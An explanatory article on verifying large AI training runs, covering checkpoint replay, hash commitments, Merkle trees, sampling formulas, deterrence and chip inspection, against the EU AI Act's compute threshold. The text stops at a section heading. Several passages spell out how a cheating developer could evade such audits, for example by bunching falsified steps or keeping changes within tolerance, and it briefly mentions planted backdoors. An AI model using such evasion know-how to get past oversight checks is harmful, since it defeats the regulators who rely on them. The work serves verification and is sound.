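# Auditing large AI training runs: how much assurance verification compute buys, and what it costs

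## What an audit of a training run checks

An audit of an AI training run is an outside check on a developer's account of how it trained a model. The developer must show the auditor what it did. The auditor may be a regulator, a firm the regulator appoints or, under a treaty, inspectors from another country. Papers on the subject often call the developer the "prover" and the auditor the "verifier", terms from computer security.

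In the usual proposal, the developer keeps a detailed record of the training run and gives the auditor a cryptographic commitment to it, which would reveal any later changes. The auditor then picks some pieces of the record, repeats the computation for each and compares the results. Checking more pieces gives more assurance but takes more computing time, so the auditor has to decide how many to check.

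### Inside a training run

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, its weights or parameters, and code that uses them to predict text. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the developer's computers take a batch of examples from the training data, measure how badly the model predicts them, and work out the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the error. Then they move all the weights slightly. In the simplest version of the method, stochastic gradient descent, the rule is:

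new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting the developer chooses. Large runs mostly use more elaborate update rules. For example, the common optimizer Adam keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight and uses them to set the size of each update. These averages are the optimizer state. Two copies of a model with the same weights but different optimizer states will have different weights after the next step, so anyone resuming the training needs both the weights and the optimizer state. Random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, come from a seed, a short number from which a program can generate the same choices again.

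*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the largest training runs as using hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to compute thousands or millions of updates. The developer occasionally saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and, where needed, the optimizer state. Developers do this anyway so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. The part of the run between two neighbouring checkpoints is called a segment. Each training step depends only on the state just before it, the batch and the settings, so an auditor who has a checkpoint can start from it and ignore the earlier part of the run.

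The example run is a hypothetical training run with 405 billion parameters, 3.8×10^25 arithmetic operations, a budget of $100 million, and 1,000,000 steps divided into 1,000 segments. Its size follows Meta's Llama 3.1. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the largest version has 405 billion parameters and that Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The standard estimate of training compute, which *UberWeb* (2026) also uses, is six operations per parameter per token. This gives about 3.6×10^25 operations for Llama 3.1, close to the example run's count. The example run's operation count, budget and number of steps are assumptions.

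One segment of the example run is 1,000 steps, or 3.8×10^22 operations. If the auditor pays the same price for compute as the developer did, replaying a segment costs $100,000, which is 0.1% of the run's cost.

### Which claims, and who vouches for them now

Shavit lists several things an auditor could learn from a run: the total compute, properties of the training data (such as whether it contains code for cyberattacks), hyperparameters such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, and the finished model's scores on agreed tests. Rules can combine these, so a government might forbid a developer to train past a certain score once the run has used a certain amount of compute on a certain kind of data.

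Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have systemic risk if its total training compute exceeded 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The example run used almost four times the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* text.

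The developer supplies the compute figure that is compared with this threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 52* text, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and includes the information that demonstrates this. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines let providers estimate compute by any method that is, in their own "best judgement", accurate to within 30%, if they document their assumptions. They can estimate it from chip usage or from the model's architecture. They have to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, but can leave out evaluations and failed experiments. An outsider checking the total would therefore need to know what each of the developer's computing jobs was for.

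On the example run, the 30% margin comes to 1.14×10^25 operations, which is more than the threshold itself. A developer who reports 0.8×10^25 in good faith may have used 1.04×10^25 and exceeded the threshold.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, evaluate models, request measures up to a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests on 24 August. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Officials can now question a developer's paperwork and test its finished model, but neither check repeats any of the training. In late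 2026 the compute figure is therefore still the developer's own claim, backed by the threat of a fine.

### The transcript and the commitment

To go further, an auditor needs a record with enough detail to rerun the training. This record, called the training transcript, contains the code and settings, the data in the order the run used it, the random seeds and the saved checkpoints.

A transcript that only the developer holds is weak evidence. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a developer who gains from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still look compliant. Such a developer could wait to learn which pieces the auditor wants and then alter them. A commitment prevents this, and the usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one digit gives an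 unrelated string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that gives the same string as the first.

The developer first gives the auditor the hashes and keeps the files. When the auditor later asks for a segment, the developer provides its files, and the auditor hashes them and checks that the results match the original hashes. Nobody can reconstruct a training set from its hash, but an auditor could guess the contents of a short or predictable file and check the guess against the hash. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random string to the file before hashing it.

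Shavit suggests that developers commit to the hyperparameters and data batches before training starts, when they cannot yet know which weights will result. A developer who later wanted to invent a different history for those weights would already have committed to the real data. Shavit notes that this is difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run, so the developer cannot commit to that data in advance. In every case, the segments to check must be chosen after the commitment.

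A hash makes later changes to a record detectable, even if the record was false to begin with. The auditor has to do some computation to check whether the record is true.

### Replay between checkpoints

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for two other uses: proving who owns a stolen model by showing how it was trained, and checking training that a company outsources to computers it does not trust. The scheme adds only record-keeping and does not change the training algorithm. At every step, the developer logs which examples went into the batch, a hash of those examples, and the current settings, and at regular intervals also saves the weights. When training ends, the developer encrypts these records so that only the auditor can open them, signs them, and can publish them or have them timestamped.

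The auditor then proceeds as follows.

1. Check the signature and the starting weights. If the developer claims a random start, a statistical test shows for each layer whether the numbers fit the claimed distribution. If the run began from an earlier model, that model needs a proof of its own.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, and rank these moves by size.
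3. Take the largest moves from each epoch (one full pass through the data). For each, load the earlier checkpoint, check the hashes of the batches that follow, and run the training steps again.
4. Measure the distance between the new weights and the recorded later checkpoint. If it exceeds a set tolerance, reject the proof.

In the example run, an auditor who picked segment 412 would load the checkpoint from step 411,000, train for 1,000 steps on the recorded batches (about 15.6 billion tokens by the six-operations rule), and compare the result with the checkpoint from step 412,000. The two will rarely match exactly because of numerical noise, which is why the comparison allows a tolerance. Jia and colleagues save only weights in their basic scheme, but Shavit adds that with an optimizer like Adam, the checkpoint must also include the optimizer state.

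An audit starts with the largest changes between checkpoints because a faked training history should be easier to detect there. Jia and colleagues argue that honest updates tend to be small, since a developer who takes big steps risks overshooting. Someone who fakes a history has to get from the same start to the same end with less work, perhaps by training briefly at a high learning rate or by splicing together unrelated stretches of training. Either method should leave an unusually large change between two checkpoints, where errors should be easier to see. Checking only the largest changes also saves the auditor money.

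A developer who knows that the auditor will replay the largest moves can cheat by doing those honestly and keeping the false ones small. Shavit notes that later papers found ways to get past the original check. The rule also suits large language models poorly. Many of them go through most of their data about once, so the auditor would rank the moves only once for the whole run. That ranking would probably favour the period when the learning rate was highest, whether or not anything was wrong there. Choosing segments at random avoids both problems, and Jia and colleagues point out that enough random picks give the auditor confidence. The number needed depends on the size of the violation that the auditor wants to catch.

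An audit also faces a different adversary from the one in *Proof-of-Learning*. There, the cheat has someone else's finished model and wants to produce a plausible training history with less compute than training would take. In an audit, the developer did train the model, knows the true history, and may be willing to use more compute than the original run to hide it. Shavit calls this version of the problem "Proof-of-Training-Transcript", considers it strictly harder, and leaves a provably secure solution to future work. An audit therefore needs separate tests for fabricated transcripts as well as replay.

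### Why not re-run everything

Replaying all 1,000 segments would catch any step whose result differs from the record. Shavit calls a full re-run "unworkable", and the most obvious reason is the cost, which would be another $100 million for the example run. It would also take a very long time on any cluster an auditor is likely to have. At the peak rate that Shavit uses for an H100, 10^15 operations a second, 16,000 chips would need about 27 days for the run, while an auditor with 160 chips would need seven and a half years. Replaying one segment on those 160 chips would take about 66 hours. Real training reaches only part of the peak rate, so all of these times would be longer in practice, but the ratio between them would stay the same.

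A full re-run would also give the auditor all the training data and settings, which few developers would accept. In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the developer releases private data only when the auditor asks for a particular segment. If the example run uses each piece of data once, ten replayed segments expose 1% of it. Replaying fewer segments does not protect the weights, because a single checkpoint from late in the run is nearly the finished model. Proposals for audits put the replay inside a trusted cluster that both sides control.

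Two honest training runs with the same data and settings drift apart because small hardware-level differences build up from step to step. After a million steps, an auditor could learn very little from a mismatch between the final results. Restarting from each recorded checkpoint limits the drift to the 1,000 steps of one segment, so checking segment by segment has an advantage over checking end to end, apart from any difference in compute.

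### Only the declared run

Replay checks only the record that the developer hands over. A developer with 32,000 chips could declare one run on half of them and train a second model of the same size on the other half, and a flawless replay of the first run would not reveal the second. Shavit points out that companies that voluntarily publish hashed transcripts do not prove that they trained nothing else. The AI Act has a similar gap, because the Commission can designate an unreported model only after it becomes aware of the model.

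*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checks on declared work and checks on undeclared work. For declared work, an auditor has to establish that the training happened as claimed, which can involve replay, and then that the model and data have the properties the rules require. For undeclared work, the auditor has to account for the use of every known data centre and rule out hidden ones. A cheater will target the weakest check, so money spent on more replay is wasted if the auditor doesn't know about an entire data centre.

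Replay helps a little with undeclared computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do and an auditor verifies the entries, partly by re-running some of them. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Re-running makes it harder to fill the register with invented jobs, but the argument also needs a reliable count of the chips and the hours they ran, which replay doesn't provide.

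Shavit proposes inspecting the chips. Firmware on each chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that accounts for every hash inspectors find. He calculates that, for a developer with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10^25 operations within a month of its end. For a run of 1.27×10^26 operations, 60 a year would be enough, because a larger run leaves traces on more chips. These figures assume that inspectors know of all 100,000 chips and that the firmware works as intended.

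## Deciding what must be caught and how much to replay

Before choosing how many segments to replay, the auditor has to decide how small a violation the audit must catch.

The developer of the example run could break a rule in several ways, and the number of segments with false records would vary widely. It could understate its compute by training every step on a larger batch than it records, which would make all 1,000 segments false. It could train on a forbidden data set and record harmless text in its place. A segment covers about 15.6 billion tokens, so a forbidden set of 156 billion tokens would fill ten segments. It could also make a single change, such as overwriting the weights at one step with those of a model it trained in secret, which would make only one segment false. An auditor who replayed ten random segments would be sure to replay one falsified by the understated batches,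 but would have about a 10% chance of replaying one falsified by the forbidden data and a 1% chance of replaying the one with the overwritten weights.

Experiments can sometimes show how large a violation must be to matter. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies differentially private training, in which the developer adds random noise to every update so that the finished model reveals little about any one person's data. The noise makes the model worse, so the developer has a reason to cheat. The researchers tested this by forging some of the updates to steer the model towards one trained without noise. With fewer than 50 forged steps (under 1% of the steps in their language-model runs), they gained little or no accuracy, and the model leaked no measurable extra information about whose data it had seen. They therefore set 50 forged steps as the smallest violation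 their checks had to catch. An auditor who checks each step with a probability of 5.8% has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 50 forged steps. As the researchers acknowledge, the threshold covers only the attacks they tried, and nobody has a comparable figure for most of the rules that governments might set for large models.

### The detection probability

Suppose that a share p of the segments is false, and that a false segment always fails when the auditor replays it. One random draw misses with probability 1 − p. If the auditor makes n independent draws, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, which gives:

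detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 10% of the segments false, 29 draws give 95%.

Independent draws can land on the same segment twice, and no auditor would pay for the same replay twice. If the auditor draws n different segments from a run of N, of which D are false, the first draw misses with probability (N − D)/N. That removes one honest segment from the pool, so the second draw misses with the slightly lower probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on:

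detection probability = 1 − (N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

The two formulas nearly agree when the sample is a small part of the run and differ a lot when it is large. For the example run, a 95% detection probability takes about this many replays:

| False segments out of 1,000 | Independent draws | Different segments | Cost of replaying different segments |
|---|---|---|---|
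| 100 | 29 | 28 | $2.8 million (3% of the run) |
| 10 | 299 | 258 | $25.8 million (26%) |
| 1 | 2,995 | 950 | $95 million (95%) |

When only one segment is false, the probability of detecting it equals the share of the run that the auditor replays, so a 90% chance of catching it requires replaying 90% of the run.

A developer with 100 or more false segments has only about a 5% chance of getting through 28 replays undetected. A clean result does not make it 95% likely that the run was honest, because that also depends on how likely the developer was to cheat in the first place, which the formula does not include.

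Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested the simpler formula on real training runs of models with at most 500,000 parameters. Their cheat stopped training early and filled the rest of the record with copies of its last real checkpoint. The auditor drew ten segments. Under the formula, at most 35% of cheats should pass when 10% of the run is invented. Between 31% and 49% passed, depending on the type of model. In the worst group, 22 of 45 cheats passed. In 21 of those cases, none of the ten segments drawn was invented, so the excess over the formula was nearly all due to chance in a small sample. When 30% of the run was invented, 2% to 4% of cheats passed, against a predicted 3%, and when half was invented, none passed.

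### False segments that pass

The remaining cheat of those 22 went undetected even though the auditor drew a partly false segment. The developer had honestly computed the first 35 of that segment's 50 steps, and the replay ended some distance from the recorded weights but within the auditor's tolerance.

The chance that a check flags a false segment once the auditor has selected it is the sensitivity, s. A draw now succeeds only if it lands on a false segment and the check then flags it, which happens with probability p × s:

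detection probability = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

If 10% of segments are false, an auditor needs 29 draws at full sensitivity (s = 1), 59 at s = 0.5, and 299 at s = 0.1. At s = 0.01 the formula gives 2,995 draws, about three times the number of segments in the run. Replaying every segment once at that sensitivity would cost $100 million and give the auditor 100 chances of 1% each to catch a false segment, or a 63% chance of catching at least one.

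When s is zero, the detection probability is zero for every n, so more replay doesn't help. This can happen in practice, because a developer who has found a change small enough to stay within the tolerance can probably repeat it in every segment. Every replay will then pass for the same reason, whereas the formula is valid only if the check's misses are independent from one segment to the next. An auditor facing this risk should spend money on a more sensitive check before paying for more replay.

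The developer can also trade p against s. A forbidden data set of a billion tokens fills about 64 steps of the example run if the developer uses it undiluted. If the developer instead mixes it into otherwise honest batches at 1%, it affects about 6,400 steps. The auditor is then a hundred times more likely to pick an affected step, but each affected step differs much less from its record.

### Checking steps instead of segments

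So far the auditor has replayed whole segments of 1,000 steps. The auditor could instead replay individual steps chosen at random from the run. Each step of the example run costs $100 to replay, so $1 million, or 1% of the run's cost, would pay for 10,000 of its million steps. If about 300 or more steps are false (0.03% of the run), the sample has at least a 95% chance of including one.

The same $1 million pays for ten whole segments, which also contain 10,000 steps. Which audit is better depends on where the false steps are. If 300 false steps lie in 300 different segments, ten random segments have a 97% chance of including at least one, slightly better than the random steps. If all 300 lie in one segment, the ten segments have only a 1% chance of including any of them, while the random steps still have a 95% chance. A developer who knows that the auditor replays whole segments will therefore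 pack its false steps together, and checking random single steps removes that advantage.

To replay step 411,350 alone, the auditor needs the weights and optimizer state from just before it. If the developer saved them only every 1,000 steps, the auditor has to start from the checkpoint at step 411,000 and run 350 steps first. With 10,000 chosen steps, about ten fall in each segment, and reaching the last of them means replaying 90% of the segment on average. The 1% audit would then cost about $90 million. The auditor can replay only the chosen steps if the state before each one is available, which requires much more storage.

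Hashes are far smaller than checkpoints, and they help catch false steps that are spread out. If the developer hashed the state after every step, an auditor replaying one segment could compare all 1,000 steps with the record. If every thousandth step is false, any segment contains a false step, and a single $100,000 replay finds it. If 1,000 false steps are scattered at random instead, a segment has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and with 3,000 the chance rises to 95%. Comparing hashes works only if the replay reproduces the original numbers exactly, because even the smallest rounding difference changes the hash. Without hashes, an auditor can detect a false step only if it visibly changes the checkpoint at the end of the segment.

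The unit can be smaller than a step. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a scheme for clients who pay a company to fine-tune a model. The scheme divides the computation by layer as well as by step, so the client can check one block of layers over a few steps without recomputing the rest of the model.

### Whether the number of checks grows with the compute

Audits by sampling look especially attractive for very large amounts of compute. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, writes that the compute needed to rule out, say, more than 0.1% false reports "does not scale with the amount of monitored compute". If 300 random checks find no false reports, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all reports are false. The limit falls to 0.3% with 1,000 checks and 0.1% with 3,000, regardless of how many reports there are in total. Cankaya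 concludes that an audit becomes useful once it includes hundreds to thousands of checks.

This is correct for a violation that makes up a fixed share of the run, as long as each check takes the same amount of compute, but not for a violation of fixed absolute size. The table below gives the number of replays needed for a 95% chance of detection as the run grows, with segments the same size as in the example run.

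| Segments in the run | Replays needed if 1% of segments are false | Replays needed if 10 segments are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (example run) | 258 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 294 | about 2,590 |
| 100,000 | 298 | about 25,900 |

As the run grows, the number of replays in the middle column levels off just below 300, and the audit's share of the compute falls from 26% to 0.3%. In the right-hand column, the share stays at 26% because the same ten segments are harder to find among more honest ones.

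Many rules on AI concern absolute amounts. The AI Act's threshold, for example, is a number of operations. The compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe also has to rule out a fixed amount, because a forbidden run needs as many chip-hours in a large data centre as in a small one. If 3,000 clean checks rule out a false share above 0.1% in the 200,000-chip fleet of Cankaya's worked example, the work of 200 chips could still be false. At an H100's peak rate, 200 chips perform about 6.3×10^24 operations in a year, which is below the AI Act's threshold. In a fleet ten times as large, about 6.3×10^25 operations a year could be false despite the same 3,000 clean checks, which is more than the whole example run.

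So the claim is safe for questions such as what fraction of a company's declared work was honest, but misleading for questions such as whether anyone trained a forbidden model. Cankaya does not specify the size of the violation and asks readers how much covert evasion would matter.

### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has had to answer the same question for decades. Geist (2017), in *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training text from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains its method. The agency starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone could make one bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium. Dividing it by the average content of one item and rounding up gives D, the smallest number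 of items that a state would have to empty to obtain a bomb's worth. For a stock of N items, the sample size is then approximately:

n = N × (1 − (1 − detection probability)^(1/D))

In Geist's example, a reactor has 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. To divert 75 kg, a state would have to replace 15 of them with dummies. For a detection probability of 50%, inspectors count all 100 assemblies and measure five chosen at random. The formula closely approximates drawing without replacement. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, it gives a sample at most three items larger than the exact calculation does in every case relevant to safeguards.

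The IAEA accepts detection probabilities below 95%. Its target is 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, 50% for material that needs more processing before it can be used in a weapon, and 20% for checking the seals on such material. If a regulator set the significant quantity for AI training at 10^24 operations, that would be 27 segments of the example run, rounded up. The IAEA's formula would then require 82 replays at 90%, 26 at 50% and 9 at 20%. The audit would use 8.2%, 2.6% or 0.9% of the run's compute.

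Inspectors also have to deal with a state that takes a little from many items instead of everything from a few. The IAEA distinguishes three levels of loss. A quick radiation measurement reveals a nearly empty item. Detecting that a noticeable part is missing requires a measurement accurate to about 10%, and detecting a missing sliver requires laboratory analysis accurate to about 1%. In Geist's example of a fuel plant with 200 items, the agency's software gives a plan of six quick measurements, three of the 10% measurements and one laboratory analysis. One laboratory analysis is enough because a state that takes only slivers has to take them from a very large number of items.

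An auditor of training runs could divide a budget in the same way, with many checks that use little compute to catch segments that are wholly false, and a few that use much more to catch small alterations spread across the run. This plan would be harder to draw up because there are no figures yet for the sensitivity of replay on frontier models, whereas the IAEA knows how precise its instruments are.

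### Counting inspectors for the world's chips

Shavit uses the same statistics to estimate how many inspectors his chip-inspection scheme would need to monitor every specialised AI chip in the world. A sampled chip reveals a forbidden run if it took part in the run and holds a snapshot (a saved hash of the weights) from it, so the calculation again has a p and an s.

Shavit assumes ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of 10^25 operations. To finish in 30 days, the run needs about 1,270 chips working at full speed, or 0.013% of the world's chips. Each chip saves a snapshot once every ten days on average, so a chip that worked on the run for 30 days has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot from it. Inspectors have to examine about 19,000 chips every 30 days, or roughly 232,000 a year, to have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30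 days of its end. He supposes that one inspector can handle at least 1,000 chips a year, so the work would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

That is a surprisingly small organisation, but the number rests on several assumptions. Shavit counts only snapshots taken after the run has passed the limit, because the owner could have stopped before then, and his 90% applies to runs that go on to at least twice the limit. Inspectors would have to examine about twice as many chips to get the same assurance for runs at the limit itself. He also assumes that chips run at full speed, which overstates the number of inspections needed. Chips that reach 40% of their peak would have to work two and a half times as long in total, so about 93,000 inspections a year would be enough. As with his smaller estimates, inspectors also need a complete list of chips and reliable firmware.

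The estimate also shows that a violation of fixed size requires more inspections as the stock of hardware grows. Inspectors would need to make seven inspections a year for an owner of 1,000 ordinary H100s, about 770 for an owner of 100,000, and about 77,200 if they had to search ten million.

Shavit calculates that an owner barely lowers the chance of detection by using fewer chips for longer. Each round of inspections is less likely to pick a chip used in the run, but a run that takes ten times as long goes through ten times as many rounds. Even stretching the run a hundredfold lowers the detection probability by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because more of the world's chips will hold a trace of the run.

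### Random and targeted selection

The formulas assume that the auditor chooses segments at random. As long as the developer cannot predict the choices, ten false segments are equally easy to find wherever it puts them. The drawback is that the auditor spends most of the budget on parts of the run where cheating would be pointless.

Suppose the auditor has the budget to replay 28 of a run's 1,000 segments and suspects that any violation would be in the last 100. If ten of those 100 are false, drawing all 28 segments from the last 100 gives a 97% chance of catching at least one, compared with 25% for drawing from the whole run. But if the ten false segments are anywhere else, the targeted audit will miss them all. If the auditor instead draws 14 segments from the last 100 and 14 from the other 900, the chance of catching at least one is about 80% if the suspicion is right and 15% if it is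 wrong.

Ge and colleagues give the general formula for unequal rates. If the auditor checks each step independently, with probability q₁ for the first false step, q₂ for the second and so on, then:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)…

The chance of detection depends only on the replay rates at the false steps. If an auditor never replays some steps, the developer can cheat there safely, provided it can find out or guess which steps they are. Partly for this reason, Shavit suggests that auditors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods. The developer then has to commit to its record without knowing how the auditor will examine it.

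*Trusting What You Cannot See* recommends choosing what to check based on the threat. Against poisoned data or a planted backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave), the client checks only the block of layers that receives the input, but at every step. To catch a company that skipped part of the training, it recommends checking just a few random blocks, on the grounds that the existence of commitments already proves that training took place. But a company can commit to invented numbers as easily as to real ones, so the client can rely only on the random checks, and the number needed depends on how much of the training the company skipped.

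Some checks take so little compute that the auditor can apply them to the whole run and save replay for violations that nothing else would reveal. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a developer could commit to segments from one run and hand over a model from another. To rule this out, the auditor confirms that the final weights of each segment match the starting weights of the next, and that the last segment's final weights match the finished model. This requires only the hashes, so the auditor of the example run could check all 999 joins without replaying anything. A developer who wanted to bring in weights from a secret run would then have to hide the switch inside a segment. To detect understated compute, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the declared work with a total estimated from power meters and other sensors in the data centre.

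### One audit at the end, or many during the run

An auditor can choose segments after the developer has committed to the whole run, or check the run in instalments. Waiting is simpler, but if the finished model breaks a rule, the developer may already have copied or used it. Shavit notes that an inspector who wants to catch a violation before the run is complete can aim to detect runs at a fraction of the forbidden size and sample continuously. Continuous checking also lets the developer delete the parts of the record that the auditor did not choose.

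In the scheme that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the developer commits to its checkpoints at the end of each epoch, and the auditor then reveals which of that epoch's segments to check. The total number of checks is fixed in advance, so once the developer has seen the last check, it knows that nobody will examine the rest of the run. In the example run, the last of 28 random draws falls on average around segment 966, which leaves about 34 segments where the developer can cheat without risk. With ten draws, the average is about 90 segments.

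The proposed remedy is to decide separately whether to replay each segment, with the same probability every time. At 3% per segment, the auditor replays 30 segments of the example run on average and has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 false ones. The next segment always has a 3% chance of being replayed, however many checks the developer has already seen. The disadvantage is that the auditor can't know in advance how many segments it will replay, though the number will usually be between 20 and 40.

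Cankaya also argues for rechecking old records. If the developer has to keep its data for as long as the hashes remain open to challenge, an auditor can return years later with better software, so a developer planning to cheat would have to beat tests that don't exist yet.

### How much detection is enough to deter

An audit can prevent violations without being likely to catch them. Aumann and Lindell (2009), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, introduced the covert adversary that Shavit assumes, because they thought it described companies and governments better than the usual models in cryptography. Their deterrence factor is the minimum probability that the honest parties catch an attempt to cheat. It doesn't have to be close to 1, and a lower value takes less computation. In their method for two parties to compute something together from secret inputs, one party prepares several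 encrypted copies of the computation, and the other opens and inspects all but one. Three copies are enough for a deterrence factor of one half, and ten are enough for about nine tenths.

They also observe that a covert adversary may weigh the risk of being caught against the benefits of cheating. Cankaya turns this into a condition for deterrence:

detection probability × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

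Under the AI Act, a developer with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to 3% of that, or $300 million. If a violation is worth $20 million to the developer, cheating stops being profitable once the detection probability exceeds 6.7%. With ten false segments in the example run, the auditor reaches that level by replaying seven segments, at a cost of $700,000. A 95% chance of detection would require replaying 258 segments, at a cost of $25.8 million.

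The saving disappears as the gain from a violation grows. For a violation worth $200 million, the detection probability has to exceed 67%, which requires replaying 104 segments. If the violation is worth more than $300 million, even replaying the entire run would not deter it, and only a heavier penalty could. If the violation is one decisive step, even the $20 million case requires replaying 67 segments.

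The penalty in the condition is the one the developer expects, which may be much less than the maximum. A hardware fault or a bug can also cause a failed check, and Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheat can pass off what the auditor finds as a malfunction. If the developer thinks this excuse would work half the time, the auditor in the first example has to replay 15 segments instead of seven. The calculation is even harder between rival governments, because the gain might be a military advantage and neither side can fine the other.

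### What share of the budget developers would accept

Nobody has established how much verification developers would tolerate, but two authors suggest figures. Shavit thinks that an overhead of 1% of training compute would be much easier to comply with than 20%. He adds that very strict verification in arms control has sometimes been of limited use because it made states less willing to comply. Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on the added equipment costing less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Both are political judgements that aren't based on a survey of developers. For comparison, Ge and colleagues measured an overhead of 4.4% to 14.9% for their system of random checks on language models.

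If the whole of such an allowance went on replaying randomly chosen segments of the example run, it would buy the following detection probabilities:

| Replay budget | 100 false segments | 10 false segments | 1 false segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (10 segments, $1 million) | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% (100 segments, $10 million) | over 99.9% | 65% | 10% |
| 20% (200 segments, $20 million) | over 99.9% | 89% | 20% |

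With a 1% budget, an auditor who replays whole segments is likely to catch only a developer who falsified a large part of the run. For the same cost, the auditor could check 10,000 single steps and would almost always catch even one wholly false segment, because it contains 1,000 false steps. But the developer would have to keep or recreate the model's state at thousands of points in the run, and the cost of doing so comes out of the same budget.

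## Recording a run so that it can be checked later

An auditor can replay only what the developer has saved. If the developer never recorded the order of the data or the state of the optimizer, the auditor cannot replay the run afterwards, whatever the budget.

A training transcript has to record the run's settings in detail. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme that keeps its commitments on a blockchain, includes the learning-rate schedule and the numerical precision. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes cryptographic proofs that a run followed a declared procedure. Its specification also covers the chip type, the rounding rule, how the chips divide the work, and the order in which they add numbers. The order matters because a computer rounds after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a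 slightly different total.

Shavit points out that a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting from where the last one ended. To prevent this, he would require every run to generate its starting weights from a short seed with a known program, so that the auditor can regenerate them. His chip-inspection scheme also requires transcripts of small runs, because an auditor can't tell from a piece of a model's weights found on a chip whether it came from a small run or a large one.

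For the example run, the record would look like this:

| Part of the record | Size | When the developer commits to it |
|---|---|---|
| Code, settings and seeds | small | before training |
| Starting weights | a short seed | before training |
| Data in the order used | about 63 TB | before training |
| Full training state at each of 1,000 checkpoints | 5.7 TB each | as soon as each one exists |
| Hash of the training state after every step | 32 MB in total | as soon as each one exists |

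The data figure allows four bytes for each of 15.6 trillion tokens, and each hash takes 32 bytes.

### Opening one batch without the rest

A Merkle tree commits the developer to the whole data set and lets it show the auditor one batch without revealing the others. A single hash of the data set would also commit the developer, but the auditor would need all 63 TB to check it. With eight batches, the developer builds the tree as follows.

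1. Hash each of the eight batches.
2. Join the eight hashes in neighbouring pairs and hash each pair, which gives four new hashes.
3. Do the same with the four, which gives two.
4. Hash those two together. The result is the root, and the developer gives only this to the auditor.

To open batch 3 later, the developer hands over the batch and three hashes: one for batch 4, one for batches 1 and 2, and one for batches 5 to 8. The auditor hashes batch 3 and combines the result with the hash for batch 4, then with the hash for batches 1 and 2, then with the hash for batches 5 to 8. The result should match the root, but it won't if the developer has changed even one token in batch 3. The positions of the three hashes also show that this is batch 3.

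Doubling the number of batches adds only one hash to the list. In the example run of a million batches, the developer needs 20 hashes (640 bytes) to open any one batch of about 63 MB. The developer should add a secret random string to every batch, because the auditor also sees the hash of the neighbouring batch.

The same method works for weights. If each leaf (bottom item) of the tree is one weight matrix, the developer can reveal the weights of a single layer. In a model like Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, one layer holds about 3 billion. Those are enough to check that layer's calculation, but replaying a whole step takes all the model's weights.

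A change to the data alters the root only if the leaves cover what changed. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of tampering with training data, each leaf covers one sample's identifier, label and file hashes, so changing a label changes the root. The training program checks the root before loading any data and stops if it does not match. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), the leaves are document identifiers. Unless those identifiers are themselves hashes of the text, a developer could replace a document's text without changing the root.

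### Why the auditor's choice comes last

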